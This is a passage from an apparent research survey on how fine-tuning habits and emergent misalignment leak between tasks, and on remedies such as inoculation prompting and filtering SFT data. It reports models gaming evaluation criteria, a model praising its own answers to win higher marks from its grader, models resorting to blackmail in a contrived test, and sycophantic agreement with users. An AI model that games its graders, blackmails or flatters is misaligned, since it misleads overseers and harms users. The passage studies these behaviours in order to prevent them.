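Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Detecting an 11-point leak would take four seeds per arm, or slightly more because the formula assumes that σ is known.

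Testing many target categories raises the risk of a false alarm. If 20 categories have no leak and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This figure is only a guide, because tests on the same set of models are rarely independent. Looking for several habits in each category raises the risk further. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for the number of categories but lowers the threshold to 0.0025. If every mixed run leaked and no control run did, six runs per arm would be enough to meet that threshold, but five would not. Naming one category in advance avoids the problem.

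### A four-arm experiment

None of these repeat-run studies varies the training mixture, the output format and the seed together. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code and the format of the test questions, with three runs per mixture, but the code in their training data always had the same format. A more decisive experiment would train models on every combination of a faulty or sound source and a shared or distinct answer format.

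The invented fact-checking data can serve as the source. Its fault is that 90% of its answers are negative, while the sound version has equal numbers of true and false claims on the same subjects. Two of the four arms use the answers "Yes" and "No", as the reading category does, and the other two use "True" and "False". The rest of the mixture is the same in every arm. The rates in the last column are invented.

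| Arm | Negative answers in the source | Source labels | Reading: "No" given where "Yes" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes/No | 24% |
| B | 50% | Yes/No | 10% |
| C | 90% | True/False | 14% |
| D | 50% | True/False | 10% |

With a shared format the leak is A − B, or 14 points, and with a distinct format it is C − D, or 4 points. The contribution of the shared format is the difference between the two:

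(A − B) − (C − D) = 10 points

If the two leaks were equal, the labels would not be the cause, and the topic or a general tendency to disagree would be a more likely explanation.

The labels in both formats are single words, so answer length can't explain a difference. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial features of the training data strongly affect emergent misalignment. Misaligned models had seemed to recover quickly with a little good data, but most of this effect disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Similarly, if the fact-checking and reading prompts both ended with "Answer Yes or No", the shared instruction could trigger the habit, so each category should word its request differently.

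Every arm of the experiment should use the same seeds, and each sound example should take the same position in the data as the faulty one it replaces. For each seed, the arms then share their initial parameter values and the order of the remaining data, which removes some noise from the comparison.

Measuring the format's contribution requires comparing four averages instead of two, so detecting it takes twice as many seeds per arm as detecting a simple leak of the same size. If σ is 4.4 points, detecting a 10-point contribution would take nine seeds per arm, or 36 runs. But an estimate of σ from three runs is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed per arm could be anywhere from three to more than 300. If a pilot with ten runs of one arm gave the same estimate of σ, that range would narrow to about 4 to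 28 seeds per arm.

The researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure effects in percentage points or odds. Ma and Anand ran a similar two-by-two experiment, varying whether the training programs really needed two steps and whether the examples in the prompt ruled out simpler solutions. Prompt examples that ruled out simpler solutions raised the success rate from 6.9% to 16.4% when the programs needed two steps, and from 0.1% to 0.6% when they did not. In percentage points the two factors clearly reinforce each other, but the odds of success rose about 2.6-fold with the programs that needed two steps and more than fourfold with those that did not. The larger increase rests on only a handful of solved tasks.

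*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is a good model for the procedure, although it concerns reinforcement learning and a different kind of leak, in which a test suite accepts some wrong programs. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 programming tasks, with the same five seeds and the same amount of computing. The only difference was that one group was rewarded using the original tests and the other using a much larger set of tests.

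Before training, Zhang registered the main comparison and a margin of 1.5 points, below which the harm would count as negligible. The models with stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the 95% upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points. Because of the margin, Zhang could rule out an average effect of 1.5 points at this scale, rather than report only that there was no significant difference.

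Zhang also labelled every result as confirmatory or exploratory and registered the replications in two more model families before collecting their data. In one exploratory result from the first family, models trained with the original tests improved less on new tasks whose tests were leaky. Of the two added families, one showed signs of the opposite and the other had too little data to tell.

The registration for the four-arm experiment would name reading as the target category and a false "No" as the error, and it would set the smallest leak that matters. It should also fix when to test the models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared in Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so researchers could influence the result by picking the checkpoint afterwards. Ma and Anand's averages show that the registration should also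 fix the rule for excluding failed runs.

Nine seeds on one pretrained model would still be weak evidence about other models. If pretraining matters as much for leaks as it did in Yang and Park's experiments, using another 36 runs to test a second pretrained model would be more informative than using them for nine more seeds on the first.

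## Experiments that try to prevent the leak

Trying to prevent a leak also tests an explanation of it. If a habit spreads because fine-tuning stores an answer format in the weights along with a skill, keeping the format out of the weights should stop the spread. If a few bad examples cause the habit, deleting them should stop it. Researchers have tried both approaches and several others, though mostly without repeating the runs.

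### Keeping the format out of the weights

After finding that mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" or "False", Wang and colleagues designed a two-stage training method to prevent this. In the first stage, they freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a block of 100 adjustable vectors placed before the input. They expected the soft prompt to learn the task's format, because fine-tuning teaches the format first. In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt and train the model's weights with the prompt in place. At test time, they keep the soft prompt for tasks in the training format and remove it for all others.

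The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning. TriviaQA is scored as a percentage, German translation in BLEU, and summarising by word overlap with a reference summary.

| Trained on | Method | TriviaQA | German translation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 17.58 | 3.97 | 6.41 |
| RTE (true/false) | Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RTE (true/false) | Two-stage | 17.64 | 2.02 | 7.02 |
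| French translation | Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| French translation | Two-stage | 13.63 | 15.52 | 1.49 |
| Both | Ordinary | 15.76 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Both | Two-stage | 16.99 | 18.83 | 4.50 |

The method cost almost nothing on the trained tasks, where its scores were within about a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

The RTE rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the soft prompt had already learned nearly the whole task, not just the format. With the original weights unchanged, the prompt alone scored 91.34% on RTE, against 92.06% for ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage may therefore have changed the weights little, in which case removing the prompt would roughly restore the pretrained model.

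This objection doesn't apply to the French results. The German translation score rose to almost four times the pretrained model's, so the weights had clearly learned something about translation without learning the habit of answering in French. In the mixture experiments, using a separate soft prompt for each task raised the German translation score from 0.88 to 18.83, which also suggests that a format habit, perhaps answering in French, had kept the model from using a skill it had.

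The order of training matters. Training the soft prompt and the weights together on RTE gave a TriviaQA accuracy of only 0.75%. A fixed random prompt gave 0.83%, so a removable cue alone did not help either. The poor results from using a small LoRA adapter in place of the soft prompt are harder to explain. In the French experiment, the adapter gave German scores of only 1.23 to 1.87. If any removable parameters trained first could absorb the format, the adapter should have worked better.

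### Practising several formats

Chen and colleagues had the model learn answer formats in its weights, but trained it on more than one format per task. They defined five answer styles: yes/no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation. For each of the eight image tasks in their sequence, they used another model to rewrite some of the examples into the styles the task did not already use. The total number of examples stayed the same.

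Rewriting 10% of the data, or 2.5% for each new style, reduced average forgetting in the LoRA model from 28.62 to 18.89 points. But 4.4 points of that reduction came from the model learning each task less well initially. The other 5.3 points came from higher final accuracy, which rose from 41.59% to 46.93%. Accuracy just after learning a task was 65.82% with 10% of the data rewritten, 70.09% with 40% and 63.93% with 80%. This rise and fall has no obvious cause, so chance differences between runs may be several points.

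The effect on ScienceQA is far too large for that to explain. With 20% of the data rewritten, the fully fine-tuned model scored 74.50% by exact match at the end of the sequence, up from 2.95%. This is close to the 73.46% that the lenient judge gave the original model for knowledge, which is good evidence that the information needed to answer was in the model all along.

The rewritten data gave the model practice at answering with an option's letter while it learned unrelated tasks. Grounding serves as an unintended control because its answers are box coordinates, which are not one of the five styles. The fully fine-tuned model's exact-match score on grounding stayed at zero with the rewritten data. The rewriting therefore seems to protect the formats the model keeps practising rather than make it more flexible in general.

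Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss of knowledge, by penalising changes to the weights that earlier tasks had changed most. This penalty, which resembles freezing shared components, raised final accuracy from 47.88% to 58.57%.

An older and simpler remedy is to state the required format in every prompt. Chen and colleagues credit LLaVA-1.5 for this practice and use instructions such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase". The ScienceQA results show that such instructions are not enough in sequential training. In each later stage, the model saw only one kind of instruction, so ignoring it did not raise the loss. Similarly, Wang and colleagues put a worked example in every RTE training prompt, and TriviaQA accuracy still fell to 0.03%.

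### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting tries to confine an unwanted trait to prompts that ask for it. During training, the prompt requests the trait, for example with "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." The request already makes bad answers more likely, so training does less to make them likely without it. Developers leave the request out when they deploy the model. Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

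Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples per task, with three seeds. One task taught the models to game a stated evaluation criterion. On new requests of this kind, Qwen's gaming score was 78.4 out of 100 without inoculation and 16.9 with an English label and some clean examples. OLMo's score fell less, from 44.2 to 31.3. The clean examples may account for part of both drops.

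They call this score "leakage", but it measures the trait on the kind of request the model was trained on. Their closest measure of a leak between tasks is how often a model gives misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions when the prompt contains the English label or a close variant. After being inoculated with an English label for dangerous sports advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers to these questions 32.1% of the time. This is the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues described, and any user who types something like the label can trigger it.

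Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the label with an invented token. With the model frozen, they first trained the token's meaning on about 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers. They then used the token as the whole system prompt during fine-tuning, and deleted it from the vocabulary before deployment so that no user could type it. Qwen's rate of misaligned answers under the English label fell from 32.1% to 0.1%. The trait was still in the model, though, and reappeared when they restored the token.

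One experiment compared four kinds of label to test whether training the token mattered. The table gives averages over three models and two tasks, sports and financial advice.

| Label during fine-tuning | Leakage (0 to 1) | Misaligned answers under the typed English label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English, trained on the answer pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token, untrained | 0.152 | 2.0% |
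| New token, trained on the answer pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

The trained token leaked less than the untrained one, but the ranges across seeds were completely separate in only three of the six combinations of model and task. Still, with three seeds per arm, chance would separate the ranges in the expected direction only one time in 20. If the six comparisons were independent, three or more would separate this way by chance only about 0.2% of the time. They are probably not fully independent, because they share models and methods.

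Leakage was no lower with the trained token than with the plain English label, so the token's advantage is that users cannot type it. Results may depend on the particular token. In a coding task, four tokens trained the same way gave Qwen leakage scores from 0.04 to 0.14, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good one beforehand.

Inoculation failed for some traits. After training on answers that agreed with users' wrong answers, Qwen did the same 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with an English label and 27.4% with the trained token. For harassment, OLMo's leakage score rose from 8.8 to about 20 out of 100 with either label. Inoculation also reduced some wanted behaviour. The medical training answers included some historical background, which OLMo reproduced 54.7% of the time after inoculation in English but only 14.8% with the trained token.

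It is unclear how much the wording of the label contributes. Africa and Holmes cite one study that found meaningless labels less effective and another that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. The second explanation fits the toy model of shared formats, where any feature that marks the source can take some of the weight for a habit.

A method called GRAFT removes the trait instead of hiding it. It sends the weight changes from flagged examples into separate parameters, which the developer later deletes. GRAFT leaked less than the trained token in 11 of 12 comparisons on the main tasks, but it often removed behaviour the developer wanted too. After sports training, for example, Gemma included historical background in 12.7% of its answers with GRAFT and 89.2% with the token.

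### Adding the missing kind of task

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the training mixture, mostly using reinforcement learning on image tasks instead of SFT. They sorted their data into six categories, including chart reading, science, and a combined category of captioning and instruction following. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 examples from one category at a time. Training on any of the other five categories cut the captioning and instruction-following score by 15.8 to 35.5 points. A mixture of all six, also with 100,000 examples, raised the score in every category by 0.3 to 4.2 points.

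Sarch and colleagues credit the diversity of the mixture, but another of their experiments suggests that the captioning data in it was responsible. In that experiment, they trained the same model on 500,000 examples from the other five categories and added the remaining parts of their method step by step.

| Training | Captioning and instruction-following score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 |
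| Five other categories | 26.8 |
| Five other categories, with format guidance in the system prompt | 47.7 |
| All six categories, with format guidance | 70.6 |

Fine-tuning on five varied categories did not prevent a drop in performance on a sixth that was left out. The model began giving short answers to every request, much as mT5 had given true/false answers. Format guidance recovered about half of the loss, and adding the missing category to the training data raised performance above its original level.

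The target category also needs a suitable reward. When Sarch and colleagues trained a model on all six categories but graded every answer with a checker designed for mathematics, the model scored only 34.3 on captioning and instruction following. The training data included plenty of captioning prompts, but the checker could not be used to identify good captions.

On the other hand, a category may not need its own data if other categories require similar answers. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and recognition when that category's questions were left out of training, and 1.8 points when they were included. Answers in this category are often a word or two, as in several other categories, so the model may not have picked up an unsuitable format from them. The categories also share visual skills, which could equally explain the result.

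The mixture also seems to have worked under SFT. After SFT on all six categories, the captioning and instruction-following score barely changed, from 64.8 to 64.1. However, chart reading fell by 5.1 points, so including a category's examples in the mixture does not guarantee that its score will hold.

When Sarch and colleagues rewarded open-ended answers, the model in early runs added remarks such as "This satisfies all requirements" to get higher marks from the language model that graded it. They stopped this by instructing the grader to give the lowest mark to any answer that praised itself. They used three seeds to compare their dataset with others but report no seeds for the tests of single categories. Losses of 16 points or more are unlikely to be noise, but a gain of 0.3 could be.

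### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Reinforcement learning can also repair some of the damage from earlier SFT. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) first studied a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a modified test. Accuracy on the modified test peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as the training loss kept falling. Errors in the answer format had levelled off before the peak, so format learning does not explain the decline.

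Reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost performance, but rarely did better than the early peak, and it helped only when it started from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Outside that range, the model succeeded too rarely or too often for the rewards to provide a useful signal.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on written reasoning, trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and tested it on six other benchmarks. The table gives the average and two of the individual scores.

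| Test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |

The model recovered 85% of the drop in its average score but only 2% of the drop on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements such as a word limit and is the benchmark closest to measuring an output habit. The mathematics rewards probably did little to make the model relearn such requirements, just as later training on mathematics did not remove Tülu 3's habit of writing SymPy code. A three-billion-parameter version recovered 36% of the drop in its average score and 16% of the drop on IFEval.

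Stopping SFT at the best checkpoint would avoid much of the damage but lose some of the intended improvement. The 7B model averaged 59.68% on mathematics and reasoning at that checkpoint and 62.47% at the end of SFT. A developer also couldn't tell from the training loss when to stop, so they would have to test other tasks throughout training.

### Deleting examples and replacing answers

According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety-related traits come from pretraining and SFT combined, not from later reinforcement learning. Filtering the SFT data often works badly as a way to remove unwanted traits, even though this finding makes it seem a natural approach. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, examines why.

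The DeepMind researchers collected different sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the trained model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising recent documents. It also resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the training set used Olmo's original answers, which came from other models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect, so the result was not specific to Olmo's answers.

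The researchers next looked for the examples responsible. They picked out 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and tried handling those prompts in different ways.

| The 734 date prompts | All other prompts | Confusion about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost the same as with all of Gemini's answers |

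They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Deleting the examples that teach a habit can fail to remove it, because the remaining examples may teach it too. Gemini's answers to a small set of date prompts were enough to produce the confusion (first row), which suggests that deleting them would fix the problem. But Gemini's other answers were also enough once the date prompts were gone (last row).

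Replacing an answer removes a bad example and adds a good one for the same kind of prompt. After deletion, the model's behaviour on date prompts depends on what it learned from the rest of the data. This matches Bakman and colleagues' finding that a few good examples from the target setting worked better than general safety data. The DeepMind researchers suggest that the remaining answers may convey a general character that tends to doubt dates, or may include milder versions of the habit that the filter missed. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

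Habits also differ in how many parts of the training data produce them. Only the date prompts had an unusually large effect on date confusion, but many small groups of Gemini's answers increased blackmail. One such group was 89 prompts where a model had refused a request, less than 1% of the data. A third habit, showing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the training prompts than on which model had answered them. Deleting data may work better when a habit comes from a narrow part of it, as it did for Tülu 3's denial of true inventions.

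The four runs for most groups of prompts are different conditions, not repeats with new seeds. The blackmail results were also noisy. Models trained on Olmo's answers were somewhat less likely to notice the opportunity for blackmail, so part of the fall in their blackmail rate may reflect ability. Ability is unlikely to explain all of it, because these models also had the lowest blackmail rate when counting only the cases where the model noticed the opportunity.

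### Evidence and costs

The table lists the strongest relevant result for each remedy. The scores come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result | Seeds given for the result | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable soft prompt | Where the format is stored | German translation 18.83 instead of 0.88 after training on a mixture (Wang and colleagues) | None | Extra training stage; someone must decide when to attach the prompt |
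| Varied answer styles | Formats within each task | ScienceQA 74.50% instead of 2.95% (Chen and colleagues) | None | Tasks sometimes learned less well; no help with an unpractised format |
| Format instructions | Training prompts | Captioning score 47.7 instead of 26.8 (Sarch and colleagues) | None | Not enough in sequential training |
| Inoculation in English | Cue attached to the trait | Gaming score 16.9 instead of 78.4 for Qwen (Africa and Holmes) | Three | Users can type the cue |
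| Inoculation with a new token | Cue attached to the trait | Misaligned answers 0.1% instead of 32.1% for Qwen (Africa and Holmes) | Three | Some wanted behaviour lost; fails for some traits |
| Target category in the mixture | Kinds of task | Captioning score 70.6 instead of 47.7 (Sarch and colleagues) | None | Needs a suitable reward |
| Reinforcement learning after SFT | Training signal | Average score 54.64 instead of 51.11 (Jin and colleagues) | None | Instruction following hardly recovers |
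| Deleting suspect prompts | Examples included | Almost no effect on date confusion (Google DeepMind) | None | Other data can sustain the habit |
| Replacing suspect answers | Model that wrote the answers | Date confusion disappears (Google DeepMind) | None | Needs a source of answers without the habit |

Most of these remedies also require the developer to know something about the leak in advance. Inoculation needs a label for the trait and a way to find the examples that show it. Replacing answers, like balancing the invention questions in Tülu 3, requires knowing which prompts to correct. Adding varied data requires less knowledge, but Sarch and colleagues' five categories show that it can miss the format that needs protection. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can even strengthen a trait when its cue is present. A developer who does not know about a leak would first have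 to search for it by testing the model on tasks that the training mixture leaves out.
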